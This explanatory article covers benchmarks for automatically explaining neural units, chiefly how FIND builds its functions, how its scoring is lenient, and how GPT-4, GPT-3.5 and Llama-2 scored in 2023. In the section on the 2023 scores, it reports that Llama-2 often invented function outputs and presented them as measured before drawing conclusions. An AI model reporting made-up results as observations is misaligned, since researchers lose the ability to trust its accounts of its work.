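# Benchmarks for automated explanation of neural units

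## What it means to explain a unit, and why the explanations need testing

Automated interpretability is the use of AI systems, mostly large language models, to describe in words or code what the parts of a trained neural network compute. In a well-known early case, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023) used GPT-4 to write a short description of every neuron in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. Later work extended the method to other parts of networks and to explainers that run their own experiments. A language model can write a fluent description of almost anything, so the descriptions must be tested to find out which are true. Benchmarks for doing this differ considerably in what they count as correct, largely because a description can be about several different things.

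### Units and activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries each token through a stack of layers as a long list of numbers. A unit is any part of the network that researchers describe on its own. The simplest unit is a neuron, which uses weights learned in training to combine the numbers it receives into one number for each token, called its activation. The neuron fires when its activation is high.

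*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of constructed functions, includes an artificial neuron built so that "road transport" is the correct explanation. The neuron takes a word and returns a number between 0 and 1. It returns 0.98 for "car" and "bus", 0.95 for "motorcycle", 0.54 for "scooter" and 0.41 for "bicycle". It returns 0.13 for "train", 0.001 for "airplane" and less than 0.001 for "boat".

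Real neurons are often messier. Some are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A polysemantic version of the example might fire on both road vehicles and winter sports, and a description that mentioned only vehicles would leave out half of its behaviour. Partly for this reason, researchers now often describe the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a much larger set of parts, only a few of which are active at a time. Each part, or feature, corresponds to a direction in the layer's activations, and researchers hope that each one stands for a single thing. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines one such feature, which responds to trucks, in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

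An attention head is a different sort of unit because it moves information between tokens. For each token, it assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and copies information from them in proportion to those weights. In "the lorry stopped because its engine had overheated", a head might carry information about the lorry forward to "its". A description of a head has to cover where it attends and what it carries, so a list of words that make it fire would be of little use.

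### Three claims in one description

Readers can interpret a description of a unit, such as "road vehicles", in three ways. It could list the inputs that make the unit fire. It could be a rule that gives the unit's response to any input, including weak responses and exceptions. Or it could describe what the unit changes in the model's answer.

The artificial neuron shows how much a list of triggers can differ from the mapping. Schwettmann and colleagues let GPT-4 query the neuron, and GPT-4 concluded that it was selective for ground transportation vehicles. This describes well what makes the neuron fire, but as a mapping it is wrong for some inputs. "Train" scores only 0.13, so a program that returned 1 for every ground vehicle and 0 for everything else would be off by 0.87 on that word. It would be off by 0.59 on "bicycle". The difference is even larger for units that return something other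 than a score. FIND also has functions that take a country and return its capital, and describing one as "responds to names of countries" would be true but nearly useless.

Claims about how a unit affects the model's answer only make sense for a unit inside a working model. The artificial neuron feeds into nothing, so no description of it can be right or wrong about its effects. When Liu and colleagues amplified the truck feature, by contrast, the words it promoted in the model's output included "load", "freight" and "sleeper". Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of feature descriptions, labels this feature "Trucks and related vehicles". The label describes the feature's inputs accurately but gives a reader little reason to expect "sleeper".

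In other features, the inputs that activate the feature are less closely related to its effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business competition and finance, but amplifying it pushes the model towards the concept of war. Phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war" connect the two, but no one could guess either from the other. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) reports a feature that makes a model produce words associated with reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs. Even when it is obvious what activates a unit, its effect may be unclear. OpenAI's post on its 2023 work gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops,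 which could be indicating that the next word needs a capital letter or keeping count of sentences.

Liu and colleagues took 215 Gemma features with well-supported descriptions of both the triggers and the effect, and judged, with help from a language model, that the two differed in meaning in 70.7% of cases. Mostly they could still see a link, as with a feature that responds to tourism and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai". In about 7% they could not. For example, one feature responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". The exact share depends on how different two meanings must be to count as different. They counted a feature that responds to legal citations and promotes "enacted" and "statutes" as a change of meaning, but one that responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone" as the same meaning. A more lenient judge would report a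 lower figure, but it would have to be much lower before one could safely infer a feature's effect from its triggers.

The same description may therefore need more than one test. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues (2023) evaluate descriptions of neurons in two modes. In one, they treat a description as the claim that the neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to a concept, and in the other, as the claim that the neuron plays a causal role in how the model handles that concept.

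### Labelling by hand and by machine

Before language models could explain neurons, people looked at what made a neuron fire and wrote a label for it. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues (2020) asked what researchers would find if they were "willing to spend thousands of hours tracing through every neuron" in an image network. The team could follow, for instance, how the network builds a car detector from detectors for wheels and windows.

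Language models have too many units for a person to examine each one. The version of GPT-2 that Bills and colleagues described has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 neurons. At five minutes a neuron, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need almost 13 years, and GPT-2 is small by current standards. SAEs can have even more units per layer. The ones that Liu and colleagues used have about 16,000 features for a single layer.

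Automated explainers come in two designs. One kind summarises exemplars, which are inputs chosen in advance, usually those that make the unit fire most. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how this worked in the GPT-2 project. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through the model and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, along with the activation values. GPT-4 wrote its description from those excerpts alone. Exemplars for the vehicle neuron would probably be full of cars and buses, and its weaker response to "bicycle" might never appear.

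The other kind of explainer is an interpretability agent, which chooses its own inputs, sees the responses and revises its hypothesis before it answers. GPT-4 worked this way on the artificial vehicle neuron. It began with six everyday words, of which only "car" drew a strong response. It then tried some emotions together with "bicycle" and "airplane", and after that "train", "bus" and "boat" among a few unrelated words. In the last round it tried "motorcycle", "scooter", "helicopter", "submarine" and "spaceship". It gave its answer after testing 25 words in total. These experiments ruled out air and water travel, which a handful of sentences about cars could not have done. However, the true concept was road transport, and every road-related word that GPT-4 tried was a vehicle, so it had no evidence on whether "motorway" or "driver" would also score highly.

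More recent agents search more methodically. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes one that maintains several competing hypotheses. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 inputs that should make the feature fire and 12 closely matched inputs that should not, runs all 24 through the model, and revises the hypothesis where the results are weakest.

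### The missing answer key

Anyone can look up the right answer for the artificial neuron, but there is none to look up for a real unit, because training adjusts a network's weights to improve its predictions and nobody assigns a role to any neuron. The MIT article *AI agents help explain other AI systems* (Gordon, 2024) identifies this lack of ground-truth labels as a key obstacle to judging descriptions of real components.

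Plausibility is a poor substitute for testing. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4 the activations of the same GPT-2 neurons in five different layouts. For one neuron, their project page lists "phrases implying successful achievement or performance" from one layout, "verbs followed by adverbs or prepositions" from another, and "conversational phrases or idioms commonly used in spoken English" from a third. Each sounds sensible on its own. Human raters who could see the activations gave the three 4.6, 3.6 and 2.6 out of 5, so people can often tell better explanations from worse ones, but their ratings are still opinions about which summary fits the visible examples.

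Descriptions published by specialists also need testing. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined an attention head in Pythia-160M, a small open model. Earlier researchers had called it a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. Across 150 passages of general text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label may still hold on the narrow task for which the earlier researchers proposed it. Haklay and colleagues also point out that two valid descriptions can differ in framing or level of abstraction, so a mismatch with an expert's wording is weak evidence of error.

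### Early test sets with known answers

One response is to build units, so that the correct explanations are known. Two small sets of such units appeared in 2023, before FIND. Bills and colleagues created 19 "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns that were each handcrafted to match a role chosen in advance. One colleague worked through them to provide a human baseline.

Lee and colleagues later used the puzzles to compare their five layouts. They generated three descriptions per puzzle with each layout and used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to measure how close each description came to the correct one. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the five averages fell between 0.856 and 0.866, with standard errors of about 0.005. Lee and colleagues described the results as on the edge of statistical significance because there were so few puzzles. The average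 similarity also doesn't measure how many puzzles GPT-4 solved.

The other set came from Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*. They built 54 "modules", each of which takes a text and returns a number that is high when the text is close to a fixed topic, such as "related to math". If $E$ is an embedding model and $k$ the topic phrase, the module computes

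$$f(x) = -\lVert E(x) - E(k) \rVert ,$$

the negative distance between the embedding of the text and that of the topic.

Their explainer ran short word sequences through a module and asked GPT-3 for five candidate descriptions of the sequences that produced the strongest responses. For each candidate, GPT-3 then wrote ten sentences that fitted it and ten that did not, and the explainer kept the candidate with the largest difference in the module's average response between the two sets. On manual inspection, the selected description matched the true topic for 88% of the modules, compared with 75% without the selection step.

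The 88% was measured in a favourable set-up, where the word sequences came from a collection of texts on the right topic. With sequences from a randomly chosen collection the rate fell to 67%, and with heavy noise added to the responses it was 68%. Many of the errors were close but too broad. For the topic "ungrammatical" the explainer answered "language", and for "derogatory" it answered "negative language and criticism". *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) reports the same excessive breadth in automatic descriptions of SAE features.

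Singh and colleagues say that their method describes only the inputs that produce the largest responses. Their modules are a fair test of that but of little else, because each module is a smooth measure of how close an input is to a topic, with no exceptions to discover and no effect on any model's answer. FIND was an attempt to go further, with more than 2,000 functions, some of which have built-in exceptions.

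### The kinds of test

Constructed functions are the only setting in which a tester can check a description against the truth for any input, including unusual ones, because the tester wrote the rule. But most of these functions are not neural networks, and an explainer that does well on them may still struggle with real activations. Some researchers therefore build whole networks in which chosen units have known roles, which is the only way to test whether an explainer can recover a known role from inside a working network.

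Prediction tests apply to units that arose in ordinary training. A scorer receives the description and predicts when the unit will fire on new text. Accurate predictions show that the description holds beyond the examples it was based on, but they don't show what effects the unit has. Intervention tests raise or suppress the unit's activation and compare the resulting change in the model's answer with the description. Only these tests give direct evidence about cause. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also use a method that needs less compute. It reads the words a feature is likely to promote from the model's weights, without any intervention, but they class its findings as correlation.

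Comparing an explainer's output with published human analyses shows whether it finds the same division of a task among several units that specialists found. Scores for single units cannot show this. Large surveys apply one explainer and one scoring rule to every neuron in a model, or to a large sample. They show the share of units for which the method finds a high-scoring description and the layers in which it mostly fails.

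## How the FIND benchmark builds and scores its functions

FIND consists of 2,275 small functions, each following a rule fixed in advance, and procedures for grading an explainer's account of that rule. Schwettmann and colleagues designed the functions to resemble behaviour that researchers had reported in trained networks, such as that of polysemantic neurons, but none is a unit from a trained network. Most are ordinary formulas or text operations. Each of the others is either a chatbot following instructions or a small network that imitates a formula.

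Each function is in its own Python script. The explainer cannot read the script but can run it on inputs of its choice and see the outputs. It then writes a description of the function and, for number and text functions, code that should behave the same way.

| Family | Functions | Example of a rule | What FIND scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 1,000 | Absolute value, except on one interval | Code, by squared error |
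| String | 1,000 | Reverse the text, then replace "a" with "b" | Code, by exact match; description, by matching test |
| Entity | 200 | How strongly a word relates to "road transport" | Description, by matching test |
| Relation | 75 | Country to capital, except in South America | Description, by matching test |

The instructions give the explainer some hints. For a numeric function, the hints are that the output could be noisy, that the function may combine several operations, and that it may behave differently on some interval. For an entity function, they are that values near 1 mean a word is associated with a concept, and that there may be more than one concept. A researcher who picks a neuron from a real model has no such guidance and can't be sure that the neuron has a describable rule.

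### Numbers and strings

About 85% of the numeric functions use a single formula, such as a straight line, a sine wave or a square root. Some use functions common inside neural networks, like ReLU, which returns $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. A generating program picks the parameters at random. The other 15% add or multiply two simpler functions. One of the functions in the dataset, for example, is

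$$f(x) = (-4.5x^4 - 0.7x^3 - 2.6x^2 + 0.4x + 3.9)\,(-25.3\,h(x) + 5.2),$$

where $h(x)$ is $x$ for positive inputs and $0.3x$ for the rest.

Schwettmann and colleagues also made some of the formulas harder to recover by adding random noise to 15% of them, so the same input can give different outputs. The noise follows one of three distributions. An explainer can repeat an input to see how much the output varies.

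Another 15% have a corrupted interval, where the function stops following its formula. The interval starts at a random point between −100 and 100 and either has a length of 5 to 20 or continues indefinitely in one direction. The corruption can instead apply everywhere outside the interval. In the corrupted part, the function returns its own average value with very slight noise, so its graph is almost flat there. A short interval is easy to miss because the explainer may test inputs from −128 to 128. Ten evenly spaced inputs would be about 26 apart, so they could all miss even an interval of length 20.

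For a further 15%, a small two-layer neural network replaces the formula. Schwettmann and colleagues trained each network to reproduce its formula on 10,000 points between −100 and 100. Of the numeric functions, these are the most like real trained units, but the explainer sees only the inputs and outputs of the whole network. The networks can also depart from their formulas outside the training range. A ReLU network's graph is made of straight segments, so its imitation of a sine wave will eventually stop oscillating there.

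The string functions take a piece of text and return an altered version. Only 30% apply a single operation, such as reversing the text, capitalising it or replacing one letter with another. Some are based on letter puzzles from Hofstadter and colleagues. One of these replaces the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, turning "abc" into "abd".

The remaining 70% apply one operation to the result of another. Reversing "apple" and then replacing "a" with "b" gives "elppb". The order can matter. Replacing "a" with "b" and then capitalising gives "BPPLE", but capitalising first gives "APPLE", because there is no lower-case "a" left to replace. FIND leaves out pairs of operations that cancel out and return the original text.

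### Functions that a language model acts out

Some functions depend on meaning or factual knowledge, such as how closely a word relates to road transport, and are hard to write as formulas. FIND uses Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot based on Meta's LLaMA model, to simulate them. The explainer sends a word to the script, which passes it to Vicuna with a hidden instruction and returns only the result.

For an entity function, the instruction tells Vicuna to answer 1 if the word is related to a given concept and 0 if it is not. The script then reads the probabilities that Vicuna assigned to the two answers, $p_1$ and $p_0$, and returns

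$$s = \frac{p_1}{p_0 + p_1}.$$

If Vicuna gave "1" a probability of 0.6 and "0" a probability of 0.2, the output would be 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This turns a yes-or-no question into a graded response, much like a neuron's activation. FIND has 140 functions for single concepts, which come from categories in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Another 60 combine two concepts chosen at random, such as "winter sports" and "plants and botany", and should respond to words related to either.

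Schwettmann and colleagues checked whether Vicuna followed these instructions. People supplied ten related words for each of the 140 concepts, and the average output on those words was 0.85. The average was 0.08 on ten distractors taken from the lists for other concepts. Vicuna separates related from unrelated words well on average, but some functions do so much less clearly. The "hiking" function averages only 0.38 on its own related words, and "proteins" averages 0.40. The "art" function averages 0.46 on its distractors.

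The strangest case is "the relationship of an element to its class", which gives 0.89 to related words and 0.71 to the distractors. An explainer that tested this function thoroughly could conclude that it responds to almost everything. That conclusion would fit the function's outputs but not the phrase in the instruction, which FIND treats as the correct answer.

Social biases can also make Vicuna's behaviour differ from its instructions. Schwettmann and colleagues warn that the model might, for example, associate mathematics more strongly with men than with women. A good explainer would report this bias, but FIND would give it no credit.

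The relation functions look up facts, such as a country's capital, a river's length or the composer of an opera. Each of the 25 relations appears in three versions, one without exceptions and two in which Vicuna must return "undefined" for some of the inputs. For example, one version of the capital function excludes Asia and another excludes South America. Across the relations, Vicuna gave the correct output for 91.2% of the inputs that Schwettmann and colleagues tested, so an explainer will sometimes see an error that is not part of the rule.

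Some exceptions are large. One function takes a head of state and returns the country that person led, but one version returns "undefined" for every man. Since most heads of state have been men, a description that gave only the general relation would be wrong for most possible inputs.

### Scoring code

For numeric functions, FIND runs the explainer's code alongside the true function and measures the difference. If $f$ is the true function and $g$ is the explainer's code, the score is the normalised mean squared error,

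$$\text{NMSE} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^2\big]}, \qquad -128 \le x \le 128,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the range. Perfect code scores 0, and code that always returns 0 scores 1. The answer counts as a success if the score is below 0.1.

Code can meet this standard while missing an exception entirely. The following example and its arithmetic are not from the FIND paper. Suppose that the function is $|x|$, except on the interval from 0 to 20, where it returns 64. The value 64 is the average of $|x|$ between −128 and 128, so this is how FIND would fill a corrupted interval, apart from the small noise. An explainer that never noticed the interval would answer $|x|$. Its code is wrong only between 0 and 20, so the score is

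$$\frac{\int_0^{20}(64-x)^2\,dx}{\int_{-128}^{128} f(x)^2\,dx} \approx \frac{58{,}987}{1{,}477{,}355} \approx 0.04.$$

The answer $|x|$ passes easily, although it returns 0 at $x=0$, where the true value is 64. It would still pass, with a score below 0.05, wherever FIND placed a corrupted interval of length 20. It would fail if the corruption covered a much larger part of the range. For example, it would score about 0.14 if the function returned 64 for every input from 0 upwards.

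FIND's instructions separately ask the explainer to report any interval with unexpected behaviour and give its numeric bounds. Schwettmann and colleagues suggest that other researchers could use these answers to test whether an explainer finds corrupted intervals. But the success rate for numeric functions depends only on the code, so it cannot show how often explainers found these intervals.

The problem extends beyond corrupted intervals, because squared error depends mostly on the inputs where the function's values are largest. In the product of two functions shown earlier, the outputs for large positive inputs are over three times the size of those for equally large negative inputs. Code that was correct for positive inputs but returned 0 for all negative ones would still pass, with a score of about 0.08, despite being wrong on half the range.

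A real answer from GPT-4 illustrates the same weakness. In an example from Schwettmann and colleagues, the function stays near 9.7, drops steeply around $x = 5.7$ and then stays near 0.7. GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at 5 and 3.81 at 6, but the code it wrote placed the drop between −6 and 0 and returned 0.7 at 5. Schwettmann and colleagues present this explanation as not fully accurate. Its error by the formula above is only about 0.04, because the misplaced drop affects a small part of the range.

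In other cases the scoring is strict. If the true function is a sine wave with a period of 10 and the explainer gives the period as 10.1, the two waves drift out of step towards the ends of the range. The score is about 0.20, so the answer fails even though the explainer identified the right kind of function. A pass on a numeric function therefore means that the code's outputs are close overall, but it is weak evidence that the explainer has found the rule.

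The code test for string functions is simpler. FIND runs the explainer's code and the true function on ten test strings and checks that the outputs are identical. Code that reversed "apple" but missed the replacement of "a" with "b" would return "elppa" instead of "elppb" and get no credit for that string. Code that misses one step therefore scores low if the step affects most of the test strings, but it can still score well if the step affects only a few, such as those containing a particular letter.

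### The matching test

FIND cannot run descriptions written in words, so it scores them with a matching test. Schwettmann and colleagues call this "unit testing", a term from software development that does not refer to units in a network. A scorer (a language model) reads the explainer's description and three examples, one from the function that the explainer studied and two distractors from other functions in the same family. The scorer then picks the example that fits the description. It does this for ten sets of three, and the description's score is the share of correct choices. Random guessing gives one third on average.

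For a relation function, each example is an input with its output. If the description is "maps countries to their capitals", the scorer might choose among "Germany → Berlin", "Germany → Europe" and "ruby → red". For an entity function, the examples are only words. If the concept is "Greek mythology", the scorer might choose among "Athena", "skiing" and "GPU".

Because the entity test depends only on the choice of words, it ignores the size of the function's response. The road transport function responds much more strongly to "car" than to "scooter", but a description that mentions this difference scores no higher. For entities, the matching test therefore checks whether a description identifies what makes the function fire, not whether it predicts the response to each input. The relation test comes closer to checking the whole mapping because it includes outputs.

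A single description's score is also imprecise because it is based on only ten choices. In their illustrated examples, Schwettmann and colleagues mark a description as successful if it scores above chance, which takes at least four correct choices out of ten. If the scorer guessed at random every time, about 44% of descriptions would still be marked successful. An average over many functions is much more reliable than a single mark.

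### The scorer and the human check

Schwettmann and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna-13B to act as the scorer. They first had GPT-4 read the code of each string, entity and relation function and write a correct description. They then used these descriptions to build 30,000 practice questions in the format of the matching test, and trained Vicuna on them. They chose Vicuna over GPT-4 because GPT-4 was expensive to run at this scale, and because results would be hard to reproduce once OpenAI withdrew the version they had used.

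To compare scorers, Schwettmann and colleagues gave each one the correct descriptions. A perfect scorer would always pick the right example and score 1.

| Family | Vicuna-13B before the extra training | Vicuna-13B after the extra training | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String | 0.345 | 0.956 | 0.680 | 0.900 |
| Entity | 0.390 | 0.981 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| Relation | 0.400 | 0.998 | 0.888 | 0.952 |

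The original Vicuna performed barely better than chance, so the extra training helped greatly. However, the training questions covered the same functions that FIND uses to test explainers. The trained scorer's high accuracy may partly reflect familiarity with those functions, and doesn't show that it would work equally well on new ones. The scorer is also related to the model that simulates the entity and relation functions, so the two could share mistaken associations that a different scorer would detect.

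A comparison with human judges addresses some of these doubts. Schwettmann and colleagues recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them the same matching questions for 25 functions in each tested category. Three workers answered each question. When given correct descriptions, they chose the right example 97.5% of the time for entities and 96.8% for relations, so the questions were clear enough for non-specialists.

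The more important comparison used descriptions written by GPT-4, some of which were wrong or incomplete. For entities, human judges gave them an average score of 0.708, and the trained scorer gave 0.660. For relations, the averages were 0.700 from the judges and 0.715 from the scorer. The judges and the scorer also ranked the descriptions similarly, with rank correlations of about 0.90 for entities and 0.89 for relations, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Schwettmann and colleagues did not run this check for string functions, which they thought might require more expertise.

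These results are good evidence that the scorer answers the entity and relation questions much as a person would. They can't show whether the questions are hard enough to expose a vague description, because the human judges saw the same examples and distractors. If a rough description makes the correct answer obvious, people and the scorer will agree on it.

### How little a vague description loses

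Suppose the function responds to road transportation but the explainer describes it only as "transportation". The scorer has to choose between "bus", "Athena" and "photosynthesis". Only "bus" relates to transportation, so the scorer picks it and the description gets full credit. If one of the distractors were "ferry", "transportation" would fit two of the three words and the scorer would have to guess between them, while the correct description would still fit only "bus".

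Near misses like this are uncommon when the distractors are random. FIND's 140 concepts include transport in general, air transport, rail transport, aircraft, airports and sailing, any of which could supply a word about travel off the road. If each distractor is equally likely to come from any of the other 139 single concepts, only about one question in twelve will include a word from at least one of these six. In those questions, the scorer still has an even chance of guessing correctly. The expected score for "transportation" is therefore about 0.96, compared with 1 for the correct description, if the scorer makes no other mistakes. About four in ten test sets would contain no near misses, and the two descriptions would score the same.

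FIND has separate functions for "transport" and "road transport". The description "transportation" is correct for the first and too broad for the second, but it would score almost the same on both.

Schwettmann and colleagues say that the matching test is more sensitive than other ways of comparing descriptions to small differences, such as that between "transportation" and "road transportation". They compare it with a simpler method, in which a language model is given the explainer's description and the correct one and rates whether they agree. In their trial of this method, GPT-4 treated the two transport descriptions as equivalent. It also rated "maps countries to capitals" as highly similar to the same description with an exception for South America.

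The claim holds in that the matching test can separate such descriptions given suitable examples, whereas GPT-4's direct comparison failed to separate them at all. But FIND chooses its distractors at random, so they rarely include the near misses that the claim depends on. In their appendix, Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge that the test is lenient towards vague descriptions and minor errors.

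The test is also lenient when an explainer finds only one concept in a two-concept function. If each concept supplies the words for five of the ten questions, a scorer given a description of one concept should get that concept's five questions right. It would have to guess on the other five and would get one or two of them right, for an expected score of about 0.67, which is well above chance.

For relation functions with exceptions, two of the ten questions come from the excluded part, such as "Peru → undefined". A description that missed the exception could therefore lose at most 0.2, and it may lose less. If the distractors are about gemstones and operas, the scorer can pick "Peru → undefined" because Peru is a country. Eight of the 25 relations take a country as their input, so if each distractor comes from a different one of the other 24, this shortcut would be available in about half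 of the questions.

GPT-4's results are consistent with this. The model almost always missed the exception, yet its descriptions of relations with exceptions scored slightly higher than its descriptions of the plain versions. Schwettmann and colleagues suspect this is because the test is lenient.

They suggest including more examples from the excluded part to test whether an explainer can detect exceptions. Choosing distractors from neighbouring concepts would similarly help detect descriptions that are too broad. With one near miss in every question, the expected score for "transportation" would fall from about 0.96 to 0.5, while the correct description would still score 1. The distractors would need to be chosen carefully because the boundary of a concept is not always clear. The road transport function responds moderately to "bicycle", so a question that treated that word as a wrong answer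 could penalise an accurate description.

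## How language models performed on FIND

In 2023, Schwettmann and colleagues tested four language models as explainers on FIND: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, an open chat model from Meta. GPT-4 did best in every family of functions, but its code passed for only a third of the numeric functions. No one appears to have published FIND results for a model released in 2025 or 2026, so these scores do not describe current models.

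### Three kinds of explainer

In most of the tests, the language model acted as an interpretability agent. It received instructions and a single command, which ran the function on any inputs it chose. It could try many inputs at once, with no limit on the number of rounds, and the run ended when it wrote a description. GPT-4 averaged 4.1 rounds per function, GPT-3.5 2.1, and both versions of Llama-2 1.4.

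Schwettmann and colleagues compared this with an explainer modelled on MILAN, a method for describing units in image networks that Hernandez and colleagues published in 2022. This explainer based its description only on the function's outputs for ten exemplars, of which two were related to the function and eight were distractors. The third explainer was an agent that began with the same ten exemplars and could then run its own experiments.

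The exemplars came from lists people had written for each function. Schwettmann and colleagues used exemplars only for the entity and relation functions, and they tried the MILAN-style explainer only with GPT-4.

### How GPT-4 investigated one function

One of the published transcripts shows how GPT-4 came to misplace the steep drop in the numeric function discussed earlier, whose formula is

$$f(x) = -4.5\tanh\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{5.9}\,(x-5.7)\right) + 5.2 .$$

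The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, and the minus sign turns it upside down.

GPT-4 first tested the two ends of the permitted range, a point just beyond each end, and 0. The function returned 9.7 at −128, 9.69995 at 0 and 0.7 at 128. GPT-4 then tested six more points, and the function returned 9.7 at −110, −100 and −50, and 0.7 at 50, 100 and 110. GPT-4 correctly concluded that the behaviour changed between −50 and 50, and in the third round it tested every whole number in that interval. Most of the drop occurred between 5 and 7.

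The search was efficient up to this point, but GPT-4 then misread its data and put the drop between −6 and 0. It also reported some noise, although the function has none. GPT-4's code returns 0.7 at $x = 0$, where it had measured 9.69995 in the first round. Checking the code against the measurements would have exposed the mistake. GPT-4 instead ended by saying that its approximation could be refined.

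### The 2023 scores

The two code rows in the table give success rates. The other rows give average results on the matching test, where guessing scores about 0.33.

| Functions and set-up | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric, code | 0 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| String, code | 0 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| String, matching test | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Entity, agent alone | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
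| Entity, exemplars only | – | – | – | 0.89 |
| Entity, agent started with exemplars | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Relation, agent alone | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Relation, exemplars only | – | – | – | 0.74 |
| Relation, agent started with exemplars | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.92 |

Without exemplars, both versions of Llama-2 scored at chance on the string and entity functions. They did somewhat better on relations, where they beat GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was close to chance on entities and relations when it had to choose its own inputs.

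Schwettmann and colleagues found that Llama-2 frequently invented the function's outputs instead of collecting them, so its scores are a poor measure of its ability to interpret data. In one example, the function responded to words about journalism. Llama-2 never called it correctly, but listed outputs of 0.8 for "dog", 0.6 for "car", 0.4 for "tree" and 0.3 for "house" as if it had, then concluded that the function was selective for physical objects. Schwettmann and colleagues tried several sets of instructions to prevent this, and the scores in the table come from the best one.

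### What the exemplars gave away

The FIND results only partly support the claim in Gordon's article for MIT that interpretability agents outperform existing approaches. On relations, GPT-4 scored 0.78 when it ran experiments without exemplars, slightly above the 0.74 it scored from exemplars without experiments. On entities, the agent scored 0.56 and the exemplar method 0.89. The agent that started with exemplars performed best overall, but on entities its experiments did not raise its average score.

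The exemplars gave the explainer two words related to the concept. If the function was about Greek mythology, GPT-4 only had to identify which words drew a strong response and what they had in common, without first having to come up with a Greek god to test.

An explainer may have been able to guess the concept from the list alone, without running the function. If the eight distractors came from eight different concepts, the two related words would usually be the only pair with a common theme. This is one possible reason why Llama-2, which often skipped the experiments, improved from 0.34 to about 0.6 on entities when it had the list.

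Researchers can find exemplars for a real unit without first knowing what the unit does, as OpenAI did for GPT-2's neurons, so the exemplar method's advantage does not come only from FIND's design. But the text they search has to contain relevant passages, and Singh and colleagues' explainer did noticeably worse when the text was chosen at random. FIND's exemplars always included relevant words, so the score of 0.89 does not reflect the risk of missing them.

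An explainer can also get a high entity score despite serious omissions. Suppose it described all 140 single-concept functions correctly but named only one concept in each of the 60 two-concept functions. If it scored about 0.67 on those, as estimated in the previous section, its average would be about 0.9. GPT-4's score of 0.89 therefore doesn't show that it could recognise a polysemantic unit.

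Experiments helped more with relations, where adding them to the exemplars raised GPT-4's average from 0.74 to 0.92. An exemplar such as a country paired with its capital fits several rules (the output might be the largest city, for instance), and an agent can test a country where those rules give different answers.

### Where the 48% comes from

Schwettmann and colleagues write that the best off-the-shelf method fails to describe 48% of FIND's functions adequately, which Gordon's article reports as "almost half". The paper does not explain this count, and different ways of combining the published scores give very different figures.

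The largest uncertainty is how to grade the string functions. If each score is the share of functions that GPT-4 described correctly, then GPT-4 failed on 42% of all 2,275 functions using the matching test for strings, and 68% using the code test. If the four families have equal weight, the rates are 38% and 52%.

However, a matching score is not a share of functions, because even a useless description gets about a third of the questions right. If each description is either fully correct or useless, and $p$ is the share that are correct, the average score is

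$$s = p + \tfrac{1}{3}(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{3s-1}{2}.$$

By this formula, GPT-4 working alone described 73% of the string functions correctly, 34% of the entities and 67% of the relations. Combining these with the 33% for numeric functions gives

$$\frac{1000(0.33) + 1000(0.73) + 200(0.34) + 75(0.67)}{2275} \approx 0.52,$$

which is a failure rate of 48%. This reconstruction matches the published figure, but the match could be a coincidence. It also rests on the lenient test for strings. With the code test in its place, the failure rate would be about 70%.

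### Why GPT-4 failed

On entity functions, the models mainly struggled to find any input that produced a strong response. The instructions encouraged them to try obscure words as well as common ones, but Schwettmann and colleagues found that the models tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help identify a function for The Walt Disney Company or Judaism.

A failed guess gives the model little help with the next one. The function for cryptocurrencies, for example, has an average output of 0.001 on unrelated words, so a list of everyday nouns returns only values near zero. In the road transport transcript, GPT-4 happened to include "car" among its first six words. The function responded strongly to it, so GPT-4 could then try related words.

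Relations probably took less luck to identify than entities, because the instructions suggested trying places, events and people, and 19 of the 25 relations take a place or a person as input. An agent that followed this advice would soon try a country or a city and get a meaningful output. This may be why GPT-4 scored so much higher on relations than on entities when it had no exemplars.

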